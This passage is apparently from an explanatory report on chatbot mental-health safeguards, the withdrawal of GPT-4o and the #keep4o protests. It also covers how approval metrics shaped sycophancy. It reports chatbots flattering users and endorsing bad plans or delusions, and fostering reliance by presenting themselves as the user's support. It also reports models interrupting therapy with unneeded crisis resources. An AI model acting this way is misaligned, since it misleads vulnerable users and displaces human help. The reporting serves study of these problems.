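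None of this is a reason to drop referrals. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT gave each of them a referral and only one in twenty followed it, 60,000 people would contact a helpline every week. The others would have only the rest of the reply to help them.

Some researchers are trying to get more people to follow referrals by finding out what stops them. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple program that uses if-then rules to address people's reasons for not contacting crisis services. The protocol *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (2023) describes a randomised trial of a similar approach in the Netherlands, for people whose answers to an online self-test indicate severe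 suicidal thoughts. A chatbot could do something like this in conversation. For example, if a user said she was afraid of the police, it could explain when a helpline involves them and suggest a friend or a doctor as an alternative.

### What chatbots do when the user says no

Tang's and Ajmani's surveys took place before OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, so they mostly describe reactions to older chatbots. Later studies have focused more on how the models behave than on how users feel.

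Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each referral up to ten times and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot offered a referral, almost always in its first reply, but they differed widely after that. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped.

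| Chatbot | Conversations with a referral even after ten refusals | Replies to a refusal that asked about safety | Replies to a refusal that asked what stood in the way of getting help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 97% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 99% | 0% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98% | 1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

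Gemini's replies look like the kind that led Ajmani's frustrated respondent to go to bed. Claude's replies keep checking on the user's safety, but they can also present the chatbot as the user's support, which was more common among chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner. One Claude model answered the user's first refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That may comfort someone who feels abandoned, but it also encourages them to rely on the chatbot when they most need other people.

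Research on barriers to getting help recommends asking people what makes it difficult, but only 2% of the chatbot replies that urged outside help did so.

Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and in all five the newer version stopped repeating the referral sooner. The newer versions aren't necessarily less safe. A company may have decided that repetition annoys people, and Opus 5.5 returned to the referral in 76% of conversations after the user changed the subject. The researchers admit that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. They also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety software that companies add to their apps, so the ChatGPT app may respond differently.

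A referral can also interrupt help that someone is already getting. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment in which people with post-traumatic stress disorder deliberately revisit a frightening memory under a therapist's guidance. The models tended to interrupt with calming exercises or crisis resources, which defeats the purpose of the treatment. They scored between 0.91 and 1 for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe scenarios three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness.

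Other language models did the scoring. People shouldn't attempt this treatment with a general-purpose chatbot, and if someone tried it alone at home, an interruption might be the safest reply. The finding matters more for companies that want to use the same models in supervised therapy.

### One request, three replies

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot, "My sister would be better off without me. Help me write her a letter." He may be planning to kill himself and want to say goodbye, or he may want to tell his sister how bad he feels, which would be one of the best things he could do.

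| Reply | If he is saying goodbye | If he wants to reach his sister |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal: the chatbot says it can't help with this | It doesn't help with the letter, but leaves him alone with his plan | It blocks a good step and may make him ashamed of having tried |
| Bare referral: the chatbot gives the 988 number and nothing else | He has a way to get trained help if he is willing to call | He gets a number he didn't ask for and no help with his sister |
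| Limited help with a referral: the chatbot won't write a goodbye, asks whether he is thinking of killing himself tonight, gives the 988 number and offers to draft a short text asking his sister to call | He has two ways to reach a person, and his answer may reveal how urgent the danger is | He gets most of what he wanted, though the question may surprise him |

The hard refusal is the easiest response for a company to defend, because the chatbot has written nothing that could be used in a lawsuit. It is probably the worst of the three for the man. The bare referral is better, and may be enough for someone who only needs a reminder that help exists. But he asked for his sister, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that he will call a stranger instead.

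Limited help comes closest to passing Ajmani's test because it prepares the user to contact someone without assisting with a farewell. It also fits the finding that people prefer partial help to a flat refusal, and it makes clear what the chatbot won't do. Researchers don't seem to have compared these three replies in a trial with people in crisis, so this ranking rests on indirect evidence.

Limited help is also the hardest option for the model to carry out well. It could mistake a farewell letter for an ordinary one and polish it, or let the drafting become an hour-long conversation that replaces the call to his sister. If the man answers that he is going to act tonight, the chatbot should stop working on the letter and urge him to call emergency services or go to someone nearby.

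## The removal of GPT-4o and the claim that newer models lost empathy

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, in August 2025 and in February 2026. A user who is refused one answer can try the same chatbot again the next day, but withdrawing a model takes away all of its answers and, for some users, a familiar companion. Protests over the withdrawals spread the complaint that newer chatbots have lost their empathy.

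### Removed, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). Most users lost access to GPT-4o that day without warning. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast, and some of its users did not find this funny.

Complaints filled Reddit within hours of GPT-5's launch. Some people had lost a tool they had built their work around, and others felt bereft, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. People had become attached to other chatbots too, and five days before the launch, some 200 of them held a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse.

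Three days after the launch, Altman said GPT-4o would come back, and paying users could soon select it again. He wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that removing the old models so suddenly had been a mistake.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after restoring it. The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It also said that newer models now had better personalities and adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

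That percentage may make the group sound smaller than it was. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people a day. The total also seems to include people on the free plan, who could not select GPT-4o.

Business, enterprise and education customers kept access to GPT-4o in custom GPTs, their tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Everyone kept their old conversations, but a newer model continued them, including long chats with a companion.

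Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which connects other software to OpenAI's models. But OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT, as removed on 17 February. The remaining versions are due to be removed on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

The #keep4o campaign to save GPT-4o was still active eight months after the model was removed. In October 2026, one supporter asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it themselves. He compared this to keeping a cooked dish without demanding the recipe, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

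### A safeguard or an ordinary replacement?

Withdrawing a model is a safeguard only if the company does it to reduce harm. OpenAI's reversal of the overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025 qualifies, but the case for calling the retirement of GPT-4o itself a safeguard is weaker.

OpenAI had safety concerns about GPT-4o. It had admitted that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion, and it listed lower emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff, who posts on X as roon, called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. The post, which he later deleted, expressed one employee's opinion.

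OpenAI gave no safety reason for retiring GPT-4o in its January 2026 announcement, and it promised fewer unnecessary refusals and less preachy replies. It retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day, and GPT-5.1 a month later, though nobody had accused those models of feeding delusions on a similar scale. It also kept selling GPT-4o to developers, which would be odd if it thought the model was too dangerous for conversation.

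*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) compiles 30 cases in which a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship. It attributes half the cases to safety or regulation but classifies the August 2025 removal of GPT-4o as product development. This fits the public record, but that record may be incomplete because a company facing lawsuits over a model has good reason not to call it unsafe.

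The retirement is therefore best treated as an ordinary replacement that may have affected safety. Some of the anger about it concerned the short notice rather than safeguards. Platformer argued after the first removal that users deserve several months' notice, but OpenAI gave 15 days for the second. Later in 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

### What the protesters said they had lost

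*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers sorted the posts by hand. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, about 27% described attachment to it, and some described both. One person called the sudden loss of GPT-4o a "huge blow" to a creative business. Another had named the chatbot Rui and felt that without GPT-4o he was no longer Rui.

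Most of the posts (59%) fit none of Lai's categories, so the two percentages are a minimum for how often people had these feelings. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, so a few prolific writers could have shifted the results.

Lai then asked what turned private disappointment into organised protest, using software to search each post for phrases about losing a choice, users' rights, and grief or friendship. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice in any way, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others, a risk ratio (one rate divided by the other) of 1.85. The ratio was 2.05 when Lai counted only explicit mentions of the loss. For the language of grief or friendship it was only 1.12, which could easily be due to chance.

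This suggests that people who felt overruled were more likely to claim a right to choose, but not more likely to grieve. But the evidence is thin. Only 72 posts mentioned the loss explicitly. Of these, 41 were worded fairly neutrally and invoked rights no more often than other posts did. The whole difference comes from the other 31, which used words like "forced" or "imposed", and 16 of those also invoked rights. The link may also partly reflect word choice, since someone who writes that a company forced a model on them is already close to talking about rights.

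Wu studied a much larger collection, 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to identify 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify and to assign each a main theme where possible.

| Main theme of the post | Share of classifiable posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and whether to trust the company | 15.3% |
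| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| The campaign itself | 10.9% |
| Users' rights and the governance of AI | 9.7% |
| What made GPT-4o special | 9.5% |
| Routing, safety mechanisms and similar changes | 7.9% |
| Handling of the transition | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| No clear theme | 22.8% |

Safeguards were thus the main theme of at most one post in thirteen, even in a campaign by some of OpenAI's angriest users. They were somewhat more prominent in users' demands. In 20.9% of the posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to stop or undo changes to the model's behaviour, such as the safety router. That is 5,746 posts, or 10% of all those Wu could classify.

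About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could give two. The most common was trust or an ongoing relationship, in 37% of these posts, followed by the model's style and the quality of its replies (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equal substitute (28%). So the campaign was about more than companionship. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* observes that GPT-5's defenders on Reddit often dismissed critics as lonely people, although many of the critics had complained about poor performance or the loss of choice.

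The exact percentages need some caution. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and so far Wu has reported checks only of the reasons, not of the themes or demands. For those checks, one person and five language models classified 200 posts. Agreement between the person and the majority of the models was moderate to good.

A bigger limitation is that both studies rely on posts tagged #keep4o, which, like the Reddit complaints about the router, come from a small and committed group. Wu's 6,270 accounts are fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Sampling by hashtag may also explain the low interest in alternatives, because people who had happily moved to another model had little reason to keep using the tag. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares 150 Japanese and English posts from the two days after the removal and finds attachment more often in the Japanese ones, so Lai's English sample may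 understate attachment.

### Did the newer models score lower for empathy?

Posts can show that people felt a loss of warmth, but not whether the replies had changed. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tried to measure the replies themselves. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, each with ten messages from an imaginary user. Eight were about mental health, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and six were about companionship. In one of the companionship conversations, a lonely retiree checks in every day. The user describes a problem, then presses for advice and grows more dependent, then has a new setback before things improve.

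The researchers sent the same messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5, and repeated every conversation five times. This produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. A language model scored each reply on a ten-point scale for six qualities, considering the conversation up to that point. Three of these qualities are most relevant to the dispute.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Significant difference? |
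|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (recognising and validating feelings) | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No (p = 0.115) |
| Crisis detection (noticing danger and responding to it) | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| Advice safety (avoiding harmful advice, leaving clinical matters to clinicians) | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

The averages and their spread imply a 95% interval for the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini that runs from a fall of about 0.1 points to a rise of about 0.3. A large drop in this kind of empathy is therefore unlikely, at least in these 14 conversations, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that the models are equal.

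The fall in advice safety is more surprising because people often describe the newer models as more restrictive. Here GPT-5-mini gave advice more readily than GPT-4o, sometimes too readily. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

Averages over a whole conversation also hid GPT-4o's worst replies. In one script, a 17-year-old who has harmed herself before describes her distress. GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection dropped to 3.6 in its second and third replies, and in two of the five runs it failed to recognise the crisis at all during those early turns. Its later replies scored much better, which brought its average for the full conversation to a mediocre but not alarming 6.76. GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8 in any turn. In the script with the lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply,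 while GPT-5-mini's hardly dipped. Each of these figures comes from only five runs of one script, so they are evidence of a danger but not of how common it is.

### Memorable peaks

The Keemans guess that so many people thought empathy had fallen, even if it hadn't, because GPT-4o's scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's. According to the peak-end rule, a finding from psychology, people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. On their account, GPT-4o occasionally produced a strikingly sensitive reply, which users remembered, and occasionally missed a crisis, which a person in crisis was in no position to notice. GPT-5-mini's replies were less memorable because they were steadier.

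The study gives little support to the idea that GPT-4o's more variable empathy explains the movement to save it. The difference in variation was large for crisis detection but small for empathy, where the standard deviations were 0.73 and 0.63, and the Keemans don't report the empathy difference as significant. More variation around a high average can also come from worse low scores rather than better high ones. o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's, yet no comparable movement formed to save it. The Keemans respond that developers used o4-mini mostly out of public view, but OpenAI also offered it in ChatGPT and retired it there on the same day as GPT-4o.

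No users took part in the study, so nobody measured what people remember. In a simpler version of the test, people would talk to both models and describe the conversations a week later.

### Is this what users meant by warmth?

The scores come from EmpathyC, a product of Keido Labs, which Michael Keeman founded. The Keemans disclose this and describe their method, but they had not yet compared the scores with human ratings. They acknowledge that automated judges can give high scores for apologetic or safe-sounding phrases regardless of substance. The scores may also fail to distinguish good replies from excellent ones, since almost every reply received around 9 out of 10 for empathy.

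Each model also received a short system prompt that included the words "Be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations." The Keemans regard this as a neutral default, but if one model is warm without being asked and another only when asked, the prompt hides the difference that users were complaining about.

The study also didn't test ChatGPT as people used it. It tested small or older models through the API, without ChatGPT's instructions, memory or safety router. It used GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The Keemans don't specify which version of GPT-4o they tested, and Wu notes that OpenAI never released a permanent API copy of the later version that ChatGPT users knew. Their result may therefore be weak evidence about the GPT-4o that people missed.

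Suppose a woman writes that her boss has humiliated her in a meeting again. One chatbot replies that this sounds painful and that anyone would feel small. Another uses the rude nickname they invented for the boss, jokes about his slides and asks whether she has eaten. Both replies recognise her feelings, so both might score 9 for empathy, but only the second would feel to her like talking to a friend. It draws on humour and shared history, which can hardly be tested with a script of ten messages from a stranger. Wu's protesters also valued these things, and many cited the relationship or the style of the replies. The supporter who asked for the weights praised GPT-4o for keeping up with his jokes and tone.

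OpenAI also treated the complaint as having a real basis, saying that users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This shows that users noticed a difference in style, even if the models were equally good at acknowledging feelings.

The Keemans' data suggest one way a safeguard could feel like lost empathy. A chatbot that is more alert to danger will more often stop to ask about it. If the woman adds that she wants to sleep for a week, an alert model might ask whether she is thinking of hurting herself. The judge would credit the model for crisis detection, but the woman might feel that it had stopped listening. This would explain how crisis detection could rise and empathy scores stay level while users still complained of coldness. It is a guess, because the study didn't record users' reactions.

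Familiarity probably explains some of the complaints as well. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, fans of the model complained that GPT-6.2 was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Yet GPT-5.6 belongs to the same line of models that GPT-4o's admirers had found cold. If people miss each model in turn, part of what they miss is its familiarity. The fairest test would have admirers of GPT-4o rate replies from old and new models without knowing which was which.

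### Replika and the research on grief

People had grieved for chatbots before. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play without warning because of regulatory pressure and safety concerns. Roughly half of its users were in romantic relationships with their companions, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users felt that their companions, though still there, had become someone else. The researchers call this identity discontinuity. Do and colleagues report that the change led to mourning and worse mental health.

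Later the companion app Soulmate shut down with about a week's notice. A study of 58 of its users found that most experienced a real loss, often describing it as a death, and many tried to rebuild the companion on another service. GPT-4o's users have also tried to rebuild their companions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that model updates and loss made up 16.73% of the discussion on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, where members traded advice on writing instructions that would make GPT-5 sound more like GPT-4o.

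Users can become attached to a chatbot without believing it is a person. The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber told Fortune (2026) that humans evolved to form bonds because they needed them to survive, and that they also bond with dogs. The comparison with Replika has limits, because Replika was sold for companionship and removed a particular form of intimacy. Most people use ChatGPT for other things, and the loss of GPT-4o also affected writers and programmers.

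### Did losing the model harm people, or help them?

Grief over a loss does not show that the loss did lasting damage. Do's team looked for wider effects in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments on 19 of their 30 cases, comparing the 90 days before each change with the 14 days after. They used programs to classify the language and posts from unrelated forums to correct for general trends.

In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% as soon as the change took effect, and the odds of suicidal language rose by 11.5%, though the second estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no rise. Stress rose by about 6%, then declined at a rate that would cancel the rise in roughly 15 days. The increases in suicidal and lonely language were larger when the change removed something the relationship relied on. Loneliness also rose more where the company offered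 no practical help, such as a way to export old chats or temporary access to the previous version.

These are changes in forum content, which can become gloomier because upset members post more that week, even if no member's mood has worsened. Most of the cases qualified for the study only because users had complained, and the averages cover many companies, with no separate figure for GPT-4o. Still, a company planning to remove a model should take even a brief possible rise in suicidal language seriously.

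Some evidence suggests that time to prepare helps. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they knew in advance that a conversation with an AI would end, especially if they were strongly attached to the AI. Do and colleagues' own Reddit analysis found no clear link between good communication and a smaller immediate reaction, though its 19 cases may be too few to detect one.

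The best evidence that losing a chatbot might help people comes from a different kind of study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, assigned at random, and used software to block more than 30 services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead of AI. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again. The break did not improve mood or general wellbeing.

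The study does not establish that GPT-4o's admirers are better off without it. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of the participants, and all of them had agreed to stop for $40 a week, an offer that someone with an AI partner might well refuse. They also knew they would get their chatbot back. And they gave up all assistants, whereas someone who lost GPT-4o could immediately switch to another model.

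The removal's effect on the safety of users at risk probably depended mostly on what they did next. Both the Keemans' scores and OpenAI's own clinical review of GPT-5 suggest that if they stayed with ChatGPT, the new model was more likely to notice the danger. If they took their companion to an app with weaker safeguards, the removal may have made them less safe. Nobody seems to have followed a group of GPT-4o users from before February 2026 until months afterwards, so we don't know how many stayed, how many moved to such an app, or how many got used to the new model.

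## How user approval and growth targets shape the restrictions

Outsiders don't know how many of GPT-4o's users stayed with ChatGPT, but OpenAI can count how many return after each change. It began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. Nick Turley recalled that this was controversial because colleagues had previously cared whether a demonstration impressed people, not how many used it. By April 2025, users' return rate had become an important measure, according to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. A safeguard that makes replies less agreeable may lower that rate even if it helps people, which gives the company a reason to weaken it.

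### How approval feeds back into the model

The incentive works through a loop:

1. A user rates a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or picks the better of two replies.
2. The company turns many such ratings into a reward signal, a score that the model learns to raise during training.
3. The company tries finished versions on a small group of users and compares their ratings and how often they return.
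4. The winning version becomes the default, and its users supply the next ratings.

A model that agrees more may do better at the first and third steps. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training step between them. The model answers prompts, the company's software scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

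The weight given to user approval in training can determine whether a model learns to flatter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone wants to put his savings into a café that serves soggy cereal. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total score and quality the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A developer can therefore train a model to flatter without intending to.

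### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that its staff called HH. Engineers had made many candidates and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different users. Four employees told the *Times* that people preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. HH also generally did well in OpenAI's other tests, which covered areas such as maths, coding and personality.

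Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to the model HH and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish with its praise. Three employees said the team set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a slightly different account, writing that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, though some testers worried about the tone and felt the model was slightly off.

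OpenAI relied on the numbers rather than the testers' impressions. It had no test for sycophancy that could stop a launch, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, writes in DT Next's *Moral hazard* that such a test costs less than $10 in computing.

Many users complained at once. When one of them jokingly proposed the soggy cereal café, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It concluded that several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of past chats also made the flattery worse in some cases.

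The A/B tests missed the problem partly because they measured approval, which flattery tends to raise. They were also too small to reveal much about rare harms. If 100,000 people had tried HH for a week, about 70 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, at the rate OpenAI later estimated. That is too few to change the average approval much, and they might even have raised it if HH agreed with their delusions. The tests may also have accurately measured what most people like. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and nobody polled the rest.

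Withdrawing HH did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, and Altman described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI then promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and planned optional early trials for users. It also said it would announce even subtle updates. These were sensible changes to how OpenAI selects models, but they left the return rate in place as a measure of success.

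Break reminders can be awkward for a team that measures use. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may simply use it more. Safety researchers suggested break reminders during very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, according to a fuller version of the *Times* article on the MIT Media Lab's website, and the idea lapsed for months. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but a measure as mild as a reminder hardly needed strong evidence.

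### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

HH was a single update, and OpenAI's account of its tests includes no figures, so the experiments by Cheng and colleagues are a better guide to what users like. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read one reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict of their own in a live chat. The table shows the difference sycophantic replies made, in points on seven-point scales.

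| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Trust in the adviser's competence | Willingness to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.47 | +0.83 |
| Written dilemma, adviser presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.43 | +0.61 |

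In the live chat, the increase in willingness to return was about 13%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a non-sycophantic reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. The letters are stronger evidence than ratings because they show what people wrote, though the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

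Many participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" although it only echoed their own views, so their trust rested partly on a mistake. When a label led people to believe an AI had written a reply, they thought less of it but were just as influenced by it.

One weakness of the experiments is that they compare a chatbot that endorses what the user did with one that disapproves of it. People may have liked the first because they enjoy flattery, or only because they dislike being told off. Cheng's team did not test a neutral version, and noted that people often take a neutral reply for approval.

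In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to talk briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. So people seem to like affirmation itself, not just the absence of criticism.

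Ibrahim's team also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, in which some had no chatbot and the rest were asked to have 12 conversations with one about personal matters. Those given a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and by the end were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, but they saw other people just as much and their emotional wellbeing was no different. The difference in satisfaction was small, and it might have been smaller in ordinary conversations, because the researchers had chosen topics in which the user was considering something unwise.

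In another experiment, with 1,099 people, users who had one conversation about a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of a neutral one did, and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. Cheng's participants, by contrast, became much surer that they were right, but they were compared with users of a disapproving chatbot. Some of the difference between Cheng's two groups may have arisen because disapproval made people reconsider, rather than because flattery misled them. If so, a safeguard that only makes a chatbot neutral would do less good than one would expect from Cheng's figures.

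The newest of these experiments suggests how much approval a company might lose by making its chatbot more accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four different sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, two told it to flatter to different degrees, and the fourth left its behaviour unchanged. They first had a simulated user repeatedly press the model for a different answer. Its accuracy was 81.9% when told to be accurate, 59.6% when its behaviour was left unchanged, and 8.7% under the stronger instruction to flatter.

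Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to improve two emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and trusted it less than the unchanged one. The two flattering versions earned no better ratings than the unchanged model, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. Only about 50 people used each version in each study, so the experiment could have missed small differences. Still, the results suggest that a company would lose some approval by making a current model less flattering and gain little by making it more so.

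Lower approval didn't mean less use in these experiments. Participants exchanged about as many messages with Naveed and Fain's accurate version as with the others, and wrote emails of similar quality. In Ibrahim's three-week experiment, people with the challenging chatbot were not significantly more likely to drop out. However, both groups were paid to take part, while an ordinary user who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it.

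Users also react differently to different parts of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates uncritical agreement from obsequiousness (a fawning manner) and excitement. People trusted a chatbot less the more obsequious they found it, with a correlation of about −0.3, and more if it seemed excited. Uncritical agreement made practically no difference to trust. HH may have done well in tests because its enthusiasm was pleasant in a few replies, then annoyed people because its fawning was obvious after two days. If so, users' complaints may push companies to remove the fawning, which people notice, but leave the agreement that feeds delusions.

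Some users don't mind even obvious sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines users' discussions of ChatGPT. About 9% expressed serious concern about sycophancy, for example that it validates harmful thoughts, and just over 1% described a loss of trust. Other users valued it, and some compared it to a therapist's acceptance. Like the people who complained about the router, those who join such discussions are not typical users.

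A company that keeps its chatbot agreeable probably can't offset the chatbot's influence just by warning users about it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

### The "Code Orange" of October 2025

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all of OpenAI's employees. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

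This is good evidence of what Turley, the head of ChatGPT, believed, and it fits with Altman's promise that same month to relax the restrictions. But the *Times* paraphrased Turley's remark about the safer version, so he may have been blaming the safeguards or only referring to GPT-5, which happened to be safer. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong described the company's aim as "healthy engagement" and said that people returning to ChatGPT shows that it is useful.

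The message is much weaker evidence that safeguards reduced use, because a target of 5% growth doesn't imply that use had fallen. OpenAI's weekly users rose from 800 million in October 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026, while many of the new safeguards were in place. We can't tell from these totals whether use would have grown faster without them.

GPT-5 might also have disappointed people for other reasons. Turley himself named competition, and people who move to a rival for better pictures or a lower price are not leaving because of safeguards such as helpline numbers. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in its abilities and writing style, and OpenAI had removed GPT-4o without warning, which angered people who had never triggered a safeguard. A person who wrote in October that ChatGPT had become cold might have been reacting to any of these.

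OpenAI could separate the causes with an experiment. It could give half of a random sample of adults a reply style with fewer warnings, keep the protections against suicide and delusion the same for everyone, and compare how many people in each half return over three months. Testing the stronger safeguards this way would be wrong, because it would mean withholding them from people in danger. If users with fewer warnings returned more often, that could mean either that they were getting better help or that they were growing dependent.

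A company can meet a goal of 5% more daily users by attracting new people, without anyone spending more hours in conversation. But HH had scored well because existing users came back to it daily, and a manager who must reach a target by December will be tempted to use a method that has already worked.

### What OpenAI has loosened since

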